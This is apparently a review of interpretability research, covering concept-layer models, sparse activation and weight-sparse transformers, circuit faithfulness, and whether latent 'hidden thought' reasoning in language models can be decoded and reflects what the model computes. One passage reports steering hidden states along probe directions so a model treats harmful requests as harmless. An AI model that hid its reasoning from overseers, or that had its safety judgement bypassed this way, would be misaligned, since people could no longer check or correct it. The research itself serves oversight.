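Steerling-8B seems to rely on the residual less than the identity would allow. Guide Labs removed the residual from the trained model and found only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that the known and unknown parts together hold most of what those benchmarks require, which the dropout on the residual was meant to ensure. Removing the known and unknown parts separately would give more evidence about the named concepts.

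### Reasons or descriptions

The decomposition starts only after all 32 transformer layers have run, so it can produce a high score for "brass instruments" without showing how the model arrived at it. Madsen and colleagues state that their definition covers particular kinds of explanation, not every neuron or attention head.

The position of the layer raises a further doubt, because the model computes the concept scores from h, which already determines the output. The "brass instruments" concept may have led the model to "trumpet", or its score may be high because h already encodes "trumpet". The table of contributions would look the same in both cases. L_concept encourages the second case, since it trains the scores at masked positions to match the topics of the text that the model is about to fill in.

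The known concepts can also leak, meaning they encode information that their names don't describe. If a "sports" variable also encoded gender, an example from Madsen and colleagues, its numerical contribution would still be correct. Matching vectors to names offers limited protection, because it tests which words a concept's vector promotes, not what raises the concept's score.

### Editing the concepts

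Madsen and colleagues steer the model by adding a concept's vector to the hidden states from a chosen layer onwards. When they tried this after pretraining, about a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer, however large the added vector was. They therefore included short phases in mid-training that trained the model to raise the score of an added concept and to favour words typical of it.

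A language-model judge rated the resulting texts from 0 to 2:

| Method | Concept present | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Pretrained model, concept named in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Pretrained model, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Mid-trained model, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 |

The vectors clearly change what the model writes about as intended. But a vector added to the residual stream can promote related words directly through the unembedding, without going through the concept score. So the experiment doesn't show that the scores drive the model's ordinary output.

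Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) edited the concept scores directly in an outside evaluation, *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave Steerling-8B descriptions of patients and checked whether it recognised those in danger. It recognised 47 of the 132 dangerous cases written by a physician. For each case, they changed the scores of the 20 concepts most associated with recognising that type of danger.

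| Edit | Missed cases corrected | Recognised cases lost |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Relevant concepts set to high values from recognised cases | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

Editing the relevant concepts did no better than editing random ones (p = 0.84). Part of this may be noise, because the model appears to have sampled its answers at random, so some would have changed without any edit, and a program classified them by keywords. Guide Labs had released a base model, which wasn't trained to follow instructions. Basu and colleagues also describe the concept list as medical, although only about 8% of it is. The result gives a doctor no reason to expect that changing the concepts with the right names will correct the model's mistakes, though it doesn't prove that the scores have no effect.

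## Sparse activations and sparse weights

Steerling-8B adds a concept layer on top of ordinary transformer layers. Sparse training is meant to make the layers themselves readable, and it doesn't require a list of concepts. It limits how many units can be active at once or how many connections each unit can have, and researchers work out afterwards what the units represent.

### Superposition

Most of these units are neurons. An MLP expands the vector it receives into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple function to them and maps the result back to the original length. Each number in the longer list is a neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws.

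One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Two neurons can hold three features this way:

feature A = (1, 0)

feature B = (−0.5, 0.87)

feature C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying the state by the feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. If only A is active, the state is (1, 0) and the readings for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If B and C are both active, the state is (−1, 0) and the readings are 0, 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 0, 1 and 1. Researchers call such errors interference. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only about 0.03% of inputs. The network can therefore represent a third feature with little interference, but neither neuron corresponds to a single feature.

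A limit on active units or connections discourages the network from spreading a feature over many units, because that uses up more of the limit than giving the feature its own unit. The limit should also make a network of the same size less capable. Features that used to share neurons now need their own, so the network must either grow or drop some of them.

### Softmax linear units

Elhage and colleagues, at Anthropic, replaced the usual function in the MLP with one that makes neurons compete. They named it the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

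SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of neuron values, and the multiplication is entry by entry. Three short lists show the effect:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

In the first row, the large values suppress the small ones. The other two inputs are both vectors of length 4. The one concentrated in a single neuron keeps most of its length, while the one spread over four neurons shrinks to a length of 1.

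On its own, SoLU made neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues restored the performance by adding layer normalisation after SoLU, which subtracts the average of SoLU's outputs and divides by their standard deviation. With this change, models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary ones at most 5% larger or smaller.

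To measure interpretability, some of the authors looked at texts that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model it came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable without SoLU and about 60% with it. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the shares were 33% and 42%. They rated only 60 neurons per model, so the difference in the largest model is about five neurons and could be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but no SoLU scored about halfway between the standard and SoLU models of that size, so SoLU itself may account for only part of the gain.

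### What the normalisation lets through

The raters looked at activations before the extra normalisation, but the later layers receive the normalised values. SoLU turns (1, 0, 1, 0) into about (0.37, 0, 0.37, 0) and (4, 0, 4, 0) into about (1.96, 0, 1.96, 0). Apart from any learned scaling, the normalisation converts both results into (1, −1, 1, −1). A pattern that looks weak to the raters can therefore reach the later layers as strongly as one that looks strong.

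Elhage and colleagues suspected that superposed features were passing through the models by this route. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the normalisation, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but they thought the effect was too striking to be due to bias. They considered their results "moderate evidence" for superposition and the recovery in performance "circumstantial" evidence.

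They later became more pessimistic about the interpretability measure too, because a neuron can respond to one thing when strongly active and to many others when weakly active. The measure can therefore improve while the rest of the network's computation moves into weak activations that the raters never see.

### Exact zeros

Setting the weak activations to zero prevents this, since no rescaling can bring them back. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and kept only the 8 largest of the 8,192 neuron values in each MLP. A language model then described each of 100 neurons from the texts that activated it most and used the description to predict which of 20 new examples would activate it. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for neurons from an ordinary model with the same number of neurons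 and 50% for guessing.

An ordinary model with an eighth as many neurons reached the same loss, and its neurons scored 60.5%. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that, within the range they tested, reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times as many total neurons to keep the loss constant. They also trained a smaller, dense MLP to imitate the sparse one and found that each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse neurons, as the superposition account predicts. Their model doesn't force activations to be sparse in the attention layers or the residual stream, so superposition may persist there.

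Ordinary neurons may also be more usable than their low scores suggest. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that the MLP neurons of existing language models form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders find.

### Forcing weights to zero

Even when few neurons are active, each may be connected to every part of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) removed most of these connections. They trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code, and after each training step they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, keeping half of the weights (0.9, −0.1, 0.05, −0.7) gives (0.9, 0, 0, −0.7).

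All weights may be nonzero at the start of training, and the share allowed to be nonzero usually falls to its target over the first half of the run. The program still computes gradients for the zeroed weights, so a weight can return if an update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Gao and colleagues also mildly limited activations, so that about one in four is nonzero.

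In these sparse networks, researchers read the neurons and weights that do the computing, so there is no separate readout that the network could get right while computing its answer elsewhere. Researchers can still misjudge which parts matter for a behaviour or mislabel what those parts do.

### Finding a circuit

A circuit is the set of parts that produces a particular behaviour. In this work, its nodes are single neurons, attention channels, and the places where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream, and its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

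For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still works by learning an on/off switch for every node. A node that is off keeps its average value over the training text, whatever the input. The search minimises

task loss + c · number of nodes left on

where c sets the price of a node. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so the program uses the gradient of a smooth curve in its place. The search usually aimed for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation.

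Circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits with the same task loss in a dense model, and the two models had similar loss on the training text. The circuits were sufficient, because the model still did the task when everything outside the circuit was held at its average. They were also necessary, because ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance.

### How one model closes a string

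The circuit for matching quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

1. The first MLP writes two signals at the token that opens the string. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark and so detects a quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to decide where to look and copies the second signal from there to the end of the text. A positive value favours a closing double quote and a negative value a closing single quote.

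The head's query, which determines what it searches for, seems to be constant. Gao and colleagues checked this by fixing the query at one value across all the training text. This raised the loss less than a fifth as much as removing the query did, so treating it as constant works fairly well beyond the task. The circuit's main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, only 9 of which belong to this circuit. The explanation therefore covers what these components do for quotation marks, but they may also do other things.

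Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It measures nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, so long lists should cause errors by diluting the signal. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than a single bracket in 10 tokens. The full model did fail on long nested lists. Correctly predicting an unexpected error is stronger evidence of faithfulness than finding a small circuit, because the pruning search did not select for such predictions.

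### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, though the advantage was weaker on one of three tasks. But the search could also find circuits for things the model doesn't do, because choosing which nodes to delete is itself a form of training and can create a behaviour. In a nonsense task, the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she".

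A second test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. If the two names always have opposite genders, a circuit can also succeed by choosing the gender opposite to the second name. Drori pruned a model 100 times using only sentences with opposite-gender names, and 77 runs reached the target loss. When both names had the same gender, many of the resulting circuits almost always chose the wrong pronoun because they relied on the second name. The full model didn't follow that rule and was right 81% of the time.

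Nodes could also change meaning between the pruned circuit and the full model. One node detected questions in the pruned circuit, but in the full model its activity at the end of a sentence did not show whether the sentence was a question. This weakens the necessity test, because ablating a node can harm the full model even if the node has a different role there.

Normalisation contributes to the problem too. Pruning shrinks the final hidden state, so the last normalisation scales it up more, which amplifies a small push towards the right word. Holding the scaling at its original values led to much larger circuits, and it improved performance on same-gender sentences in one model but worsened it in another.

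Drori set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, which Drori thinks may give more faithful circuits. The results cast doubt on the pruning method but leave open whether sparse weights make a model easier to understand. A comment on the post proposes a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which deleted nodes to restore so as to do the most damage. A circuit that works only because the effects of the deletions cancel out would fail this test.

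### Explaining single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study when a single weight matters across all kinds of text, without pruning. They set the weight to zero, find the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write short programs that describe those places. For example, one weight in the OpenAI model matters at the Python keywords "import" and "from".

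To test a description, they restore the weight only where it applies, and then only where it doesn't:

recovery = 1 − (loss when restored where the description applies − original loss) / rise in loss without the weight

inverse = the same, with the weight restored everywhere else

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.300 to 2.310. Restoring the weight only on tokens where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.302, and restoring it only on the other tokens lowers the loss to 2.309. Recovery is 0.8, inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.8, which is above the required 0.75. The description must also apply to no more than half of all tokens, because a description that applied to every token would have a recovery of 1.

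The table gives the share of nonzero MLP weights whose descriptions passed on text that the language model had not seen:

| Model | One new sample | Reliably, over ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Part of the gap could be measurement noise, because removing a weight from a dense model usually changes the loss very little and small changes are hard to measure precisely. But the ranking also held among weights with similar effects, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

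Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable description. Some may have roles that these programs cannot easily express, since the programs mostly check one token and its neighbours. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also note that a description shows when a weight matters but not what it computes. They found a neuron that responds to numbers and has nine input weights, several of which matter for numbers of different lengths, a distinction that the label "detects digits" would not show.

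### Cost and scale

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. Gao and colleagues conclude that such models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. They found the following trade-offs:

| Change | Loss on training text | Circuits |
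|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total size | Worse | Smaller |
| Larger total size, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |
| More training text | Better | Generally larger |

The second row is the encouraging one. With the same number of connections, a larger model can arrange them in more ways and has fewer per neuron. But Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the tasks they explained are very simple.

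Training for sparse attention takes less compute. Barez and colleagues describe fine-tuning an existing language model so that each attention head attends to only a few tokens, with performance close to the original. This makes the routes between tokens easier to trace but leaves the MLPs as they were.

A sparse model can also keep a dense part for computations that are easy to describe. Gao and colleagues use a full table of token pairs that records how likely each token is to follow the current one, and add its entries to the model's final scores. This improves the loss and frees the sparse weights for other tasks. The table's output depends only on the current token, so it cannot contain a hidden, more elaborate computation.

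Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim credit Drori with a broader version, in which a sparse core with a dense output head recovers more of the lost capability. Drori's post describes no such head, so the evidence for this gain is weak. A dense head would also be harder to read than the table. If it is a single matrix, like the unembedding, each feature's effect on each word is still a single number, but the head could combine many weak signals that no circuit diagram would show.

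### Bridges to a dense model

In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train a new model a downside of the approach. The alternative is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one that already exists. Gao and colleagues connect the two with bridges, which translate the hidden state of one model into that of the other before every attention layer and every MLP. The dense model stays as it is, while the sparse model and the bridges train on

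ordinary loss + translation error + KL(dense ‖ dense, then sparse) + KL(dense ‖ sparse, then dense)

The last two terms come from hybrid runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. They penalise any difference between the hybrid run's prediction and the dense model's, summed over all the crossing points.

On the quotation-mark task, Gao and colleagues gave both models a string that opened with a double quote and calculated how the sparse model's quote-type signal would differ for a single quote. They translated this difference through the bridge and added it to the dense model's state, which made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. They also changed a signal for lines that should end in a colon, which had a weaker effect in the expected direction.

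These tests show that the dense model uses the translated directions, but not that it computes those signals or acts on them the way the sparse model does. Two programs can multiply 12 by 5 differently, one by adding 12 five times and the other by looking up the answer, and a translator for their inputs and outputs would still work perfectly. Bridges before every attention layer and MLP leave less room for such differences, but training covers only runs that cross between the models once. Any translation error is also a part of one model that the other doesn't account for.

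Tests of the whole mechanism would be more convincing. In the quotation circuit, the quote detector determines where the head attends, and the quote type determines what it copies. If the dense model works the same way, changing the translated detector should move its attention, and changing the translated quote type should alter only what it copies. Deleting whatever is irrelevant according to the sparse circuit should not change the dense model's answer. A useful control would be a sparse model trained independently, with bridges fitted afterwards. If it steered the dense model just as well, successful steering would show only that both models represent the quote type, as any model that does the task must.

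The long-list error is a step in this direction because it also occurred in dense models of similar capability. But those models may have failed for another reason, and Gao and colleagues describe their work with bridges as preliminary.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan et al., 2026) starts from the dense model's own weights instead. The method replaces the model's attention and MLP matrices with sparse factors (matrices that are mostly zeros), and one version needs no data. Working from the original weights ties the explanation more closely to them than training a separate model does. However, when Yan et al. replace all the matrices at once, they fine-tune the remaining values, so the result needs the same tests as a bridged model.

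## Supervising hidden reasoning steps

Sparse circuits explain short behaviours such as closing a quotation mark. For longer problems, a language model usually writes out its reasoning as readable text before it answers, which is called chain of thought. In latent reasoning, the model reasons in its hidden states and writes only the answer. This is faster, but the steps are now vectors that people can't read. Several groups have tried to make those vectors decodable through training.

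When a model writes text, each token it picks becomes its next input. In latent reasoning, the model's last hidden state becomes the next input instead. We call this state a hidden thought. Hidden thoughts take up extra positions between the question and the answer. Looped language models also reason in hidden states, but they do it by repeating layers at every position.

### Replacing written steps one at a time

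Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a method called COCONUT, short for "chain of continuous thought". It starts with a model that writes its steps and removes them in stages. Take a GSM8K problem about someone who solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. With two hidden thoughts per step, the training sequences are:

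| Stage | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70, answer 70 |
| 1 | 2 hidden thoughts, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70, answer 70 |
| 2 | 4 hidden thoughts, 30 + 40 = 70, answer 70 |
| 3 | 6 hidden thoughts, answer 70 |

The loss is the cross-entropy of the remaining text. It doesn't apply to the thoughts themselves, so it trains them only to help predict what comes next. Hao and colleagues stress that it does not push a thought to summarise the step it replaces.

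They tested COCONUT on GPT-2 with GSM8K and with ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories. A ProsQA puzzle lists rules such as "Every yumpus is a rempus" and asks which of two categories someone belongs to, so the solver has to find a chain of rules that leads to one of them.

| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
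| COCONUT | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, with pause tokens as thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, without thoughts | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Hidden thoughts, without stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |

A pause token enters the model as the same vector every time, so unlike a hidden thought, it cannot pass on the result of a step. Pause tokens did almost as well as hidden thoughts on ProsQA, so the staged training accounts for nearly all the improvement there. On GSM8K, hidden thoughts scored ten points higher than pause tokens.

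When Hao and colleagues made the model continue in words after one or two hidden thoughts on ProsQA, it spread its probability over several possible next categories. They interpret this as a search that keeps several paths open at once. The model may search this way, but the pause-token result shows that it can reach nearly the same accuracy without hidden thoughts.

### Distilling written steps into hidden ones

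CODI, a method from Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, trains hidden thoughts in a single stage. One model plays two roles. As the teacher, it learns to write the steps and the answer. As the student, it produces six hidden thoughts and then answers. The objective is

total loss = α·L_teacher + β·L_student + γ·L_distil

L_distil = average over layers of |stopgrad(h_teacher) − h_student|

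The first two terms are ordinary cross-entropies. The third compares the hidden states of the two roles at one token, the colon in "The answer is:". By then the teacher has read the written steps, so the student has to reach a similar state from its thoughts. The teacher's text leaves out the last step because otherwise the teacher could copy the answer from it. Including that step cut accuracy on GSM8K from 43.7% to 31.7%.

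CODI nearly matched written reasoning with GPT-2 (43.7% against 44.1%) but fell further behind with a 1-billion-parameter Llama (55.6% against 61.6%). Removing the distillation term lowered the GPT-2 score to 24.5%.

No term in this loss trains the thoughts to be decodable, but many are. Shen and colleagues applied the unembedding to the thoughts from problems the model answered correctly, and compared the top five tokens with the intermediate results in the reference solution. The tokens matched these results in 97.1% of cases for problems with one intermediate step and 75.0% for problems with three.

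They also tested whether the thoughts contributed anything beyond these decoded results. They trained GPT-2 to write out CODI's decoded results as its reasoning, and it scored 34.0%, or 35.7% with the decoded operators included, compared with CODI's 43.7%. The thoughts therefore seem to carry useful content that decoding misses, though CODI was also trained to write full solutions, which could explain part of the gap.

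### A decoder for every step

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced *SIM-CoT*, which adds a loss on each hidden thought. They had found that COCONUT could collapse when they gave it more thoughts. Accuracy fell as low as 12.5% with five thoughts. The failed model's thoughts were nearly the same and decoded mostly to numbers, with hardly any operators.

During training, SIM-CoT attaches a second language model, the decoder, which receives a single thought zₖ and has to write out step k:

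L_step = − sum over steps k and tokens t of log p(token t of step k | zₖ, earlier tokens of step k)

total loss = λ₁·L_step + λ₂·L_answer

The gradient passes through the decoder into the thought. After training, the model runs without the decoder, but researchers can still use the decoder to read the thoughts.

In the crossword problem, the second thought has to let the decoder write "5 × 8 = 40". The decoder is a full language model and receives the correct earlier tokens in training, so it could compute 40 from "5 × 8". A low step loss shows that the thought identifies the step, but not that it contains the result.

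The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model and method | Without SIM-CoT | With SIM-CoT | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, COCONUT | 36.6% | 44.8% | 42.7% |
| GPT-2, CODI | 42.0% | 42.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama 1B, COCONUT | 33.2% | 42.2% | 58.4% |
| Llama 1B, CODI | 52.7% | 56.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3B, CODI | 60.8% | 62.3% | 71.5% |
| Llama 8B, CODI | 61.1% | 64.1% | 71.7% |

Unlike most of the losses in earlier sections, this one raises accuracy. The baseline model's hidden steps had little guidance, so supervising what each step represents also helps the model learn the task. In the two larger models, hidden reasoning still trails written reasoning by more than seven points. Wei and colleagues support their claim of interpretability with decoded examples, but these are not evidence that the model uses the decoded content.

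CoLT applies step supervision to a model that answers questions about images, Qwen3-VL-8B. Hu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CoLT*, give it three hidden thoughts and a small decoder with 0.6 billion parameters. They add three terms to the answer loss, each with a weight of 0.2:

forward = −log p(text of step k+1 | hₖ)

backward = |dir(h̃ₖ) − stopgrad(dir(hₖ))|²

internal = 1 − cos(f(hₖ), stopgrad(hₖ₊₁))

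Here hₖ is a thought, h̃ₖ is the decoder's hidden state after it reads the text of step k−1, dir rescales a vector to length 1, and f is a small network that predicts the next thought. The forward term resembles SIM-CoT's, except that each thought must decode to the next step.

CoLT averaged 79.1% across eight benchmarks, compared with 75.7% for written reasoning and 69.5% for direct answers. It ran about ten times as fast as written reasoning. On four of these benchmarks, hidden thoughts without any of the three terms scored 63.6%, no better than direct answers. The forward term alone raised the score to 68.0%, the backward term alone to 69.3%, and all three together to 74.8%.

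According to its formula, the backward term trains the decoder but not the thoughts, because the gradient is stopped. Used alone, it should therefore leave the main model unchanged, yet it produced the largest gain of any single term. The code may not match the printed formula, or the gain may have another cause. As with SIM-CoT, the evidence that the thoughts are meaningful consists of decoded examples, in this case two. Hu and colleagues did not replace any thoughts to see whether the answer changed.

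### Changing the thoughts

Others have run such tests on COCONUT and CODI. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with COCONUT and swapped hidden thoughts between MMLU questions. Accuracy fell by at most 3.4 points, compared with 19 to 50 points when they swapped written steps.

Zhang and colleagues also pushed the states along directions found by probes, for example to make a model treat a harmful request as harmless. In Llama 3 8B, this worked in 50% of cases when they changed the states of written steps and in 5% when they changed hidden thoughts. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the rates were close, at 11.9% and 9.6%. They conclude that the hidden thoughts are placeholders and that the base model does the reasoning directly.

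That conclusion is broader than the evidence. The models had learned to use hidden thoughts on ProntoQA, another set of logic puzzles, but the tests used exam questions and harmful requests. The models may never have learned to encode anything relevant to those tasks in their hidden thoughts.

The hidden reasoning steps may not have been necessary on the logic puzzles either. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, cut the hidden reasoning short in GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama. On ProntoQA and ProsQA, COCONUT and CODI almost always gave the same answer with no hidden steps, while models with written reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their steps. On arithmetic, all the models needed at least some of their steps.

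Dilgren and Wiegreffe then trained single models that could answer directly, with written steps or with hidden thoughts, so all three modes had the same training data. On the logic puzzles, direct answers scored within 0.4 points of hidden reasoning. Even on arithmetic, hidden thoughts clearly helped only one of four models, by 5.9 points. Training several modes together may have weakened the hidden one, but the result, like that of the pause-token experiment, suggests that much of the benefit comes from training.

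Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set one thought at a time to zero and counted how often the answer changed. On GSM8K, this changed 10% to 20% of answers or more in several models, depending on the step. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. COCONUT was generally more sensitive than CODI, and stronger base models were less sensitive. As with any ablation, these figures could be too high because zeroing a thought puts the model in an unnatural state, or too low because the model may hold copies of the same information elsewhere.

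Li and colleagues traced how the steps depend on one another by zeroing one step and measuring how much the prediction decoded at each later step shifted. In written reasoning, most of the influence went to the next step. In hidden reasoning, the influence often skipped to later steps, and in COCONUT it often went straight to the last one. A list of decoded thoughts may therefore look like a chain even if the model doesn't use them in that order.

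### Decoding a whole solution

On arithmetic, where the thoughts matter more, Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for complete solutions by decoding each thought to its top ten tokens and checking whether every step of a known solution appeared in a possible order. When they also accepted numbers from the question as inputs to a step, they found a solution for 93% of the correct answers from COCONUT with GPT-2, and for 65% to 71% from the other three models. Solutions taken from other problems appeared only 2% to 8% of the time, so the matches don't come merely from searching many tokens. For wrong answers, a correct solution appeared 24% to 36% of the time.

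They describe this evidence as correlational. They also tried a method that doesn't need a known solution. Suppose a thought decodes to 40 and the question contains 5 and 8. The method proposes the step 5 × 8 = 40, changes the 8 in the question to 9, and checks whether the same thought now decodes to 45. In 93% of the problems that COCONUT with GPT-2 answered correctly, every step passed at least one of three such checks. In 67%, every step passed all three.

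These checks are good evidence that the decoded number depends on the question in the expected way. They don't test whether the answer depends on the thought, so the answer could still come from a parallel copy of the calculation. To test this, a researcher would have to change the thought from 40 to 45, leave the question unchanged, and check whether the answer becomes 75.

### Accuracy up, responsiveness down

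In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) tracked hidden reasoning over the course of training. They changed one rule in ProsQA puzzles so that the other answer became correct. For example, a puzzle with invented names might state that Alex is a zumpus, every zumpus is a lorpus and every lorpus is a rempus, then ask whether Alex is a rempus or a bompus. Changing the last rule to "Every lorpus is a bompus" changes the answer from rempus to bompus.

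A search program confirmed that, after each edit, the old answer no longer followed from the rules and the new one did. Such an edit existed for 405 of the 500 test puzzles. In the other 95, a second path led to the old answer, so no single edit could change it.

Write A for the original answer and B for the correct answer after the edit. Jin and colleagues define

counterfactual responsiveness = P(model answers B after the edit | it answered A before)

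Responsiveness is the share of puzzles solved in their original version that the model also solves in their edited version. After 20 epochs (passes through the training data), COCONUT with GPT-2 solved 367 of the 405 original puzzles and the edited versions of 104 of those, so its responsiveness was 28.3%.

From epoch 11 to epoch 20, as training moved from two hidden steps to three, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6% while responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. At epoch 48, accuracy was 96.5% and responsiveness was 16.6%. The model mostly kept its old answer after the edit. Two more training runs with different random seeds showed the same drop in responsiveness, and so did a 1-billion-parameter Llama.

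For comparison, responsiveness was 72.5% for written reasoning, 3.8% for CODI, and 0.3% for a model trained on answers alone. Choosing between the two answers at random would give 50%. Figures far below that suggest the models rely on some cue in the puzzle that usually indicates the right answer and that the edit doesn't change.

Unfamiliar puzzles could also confuse a model, so Jin and colleagues edited 345 puzzles without changing the answers. At epoch 48, the model solved 96.8% of these, but only 20.9% of the same puzzles when a different edit changed the answer. This rules out general confusion and is also what we would expect if the model ignored the edits.

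Next, they replaced all the hidden thoughts with random noise of the same length and counted how many answers changed. They did this for ProsQA and two versions of GSM8K, one with two answer options and one where the model had to produce the number. Each version had its own COCONUT model.

| Task | Answers changed, early in training | Answers changed, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| ProsQA | 13.9% | 0.0% |
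| GSM8K, two options | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| GSM8K, open answer | 64.1% | 87.4% |

On open-ended arithmetic, the model came to depend more on its thoughts, while on the other two tasks it came to depend less. Open answers are easier to disturb than two-option answers, because there are many wrong numbers but only one wrong option. This probably explains some of the difference in how much the model depends on its thoughts across tasks, but it doesn't obviously explain why the trends go in opposite directions. Replacing the thoughts with those from another question, instead of with noise, gave the same pattern.

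Accuracy was again a poor guide to how much the model used its hidden thoughts. On the two-option version, COCONUT scored 86.8%, compared with 82.8% for written reasoning, although noise changed few of its answers. On the open version, where the thoughts mattered most, it scored 35.6%, compared with 44.6% for written reasoning.

Jin and colleagues also swapped hidden thoughts between the original and edited versions of each ProsQA puzzle. If the thoughts carried the path to the answer, the answer should have changed with them, but only 2 of 2,430 answers changed. The tests included epoch 15, when the model still followed about two thirds of the edits. At that point it had only two hidden steps and wrote out the rest, so the edits probably affected the answer through the rules in the puzzle and the written steps.

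### Restoring a target for each hidden step

The timing suggested that responsiveness disappeared because the written steps were removed. To check this, Jin and colleagues kept the model at two hidden steps for six more epochs. Responsiveness stayed between 64% and 69%, then dropped to 44% in the first epoch with three hidden steps. Responsiveness fell most on three-step puzzles, whose steps were now all hidden.

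Their remedy was a decoding loss. In standard COCONUT, a written step takes its training target with it when it disappears. Jin and colleagues gave each hidden thought hⱼ a new target cⱼ, the first token of the category reached in the step it replaces:

loss = −(sum over remaining text tokens of log p(token) + sum over replaced steps j of log p(cⱼ | hⱼ)) / number of terms

The probability p(cⱼ | hⱼ) comes from applying the model's own unembedding to the thought. This readout is much simpler than SIM-CoT's decoder and is less able to fill in the step by itself.

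They also tried replay, in which about 30% of the training examples come from an earlier stage and keep at least one written step. All the hidden-reasoning runs below start from the same GPT-2 model, saved before any step was hidden.

| Training | Accuracy | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard COCONUT | 89.6% | 10.1% |
| With a target for each hidden step | 95.6% | 29.6% |
| With replay | 91.7% | 9.3% |
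| With both | 95.8% | 28.2% |
| Written steps | 75.6% | 72.5% |
| Answer only | 80.2% | 0.3% |

The decoding loss nearly tripled responsiveness and raised accuracy by six points. It had a similar effect when started from a later point in training, raising responsiveness from 13.3% to 29.2%. Replay helped only when the model could write some of its steps. With two hidden thoughts and the rest in text, the replay model's responsiveness was 53.2%, but its accuracy was 83.6%.

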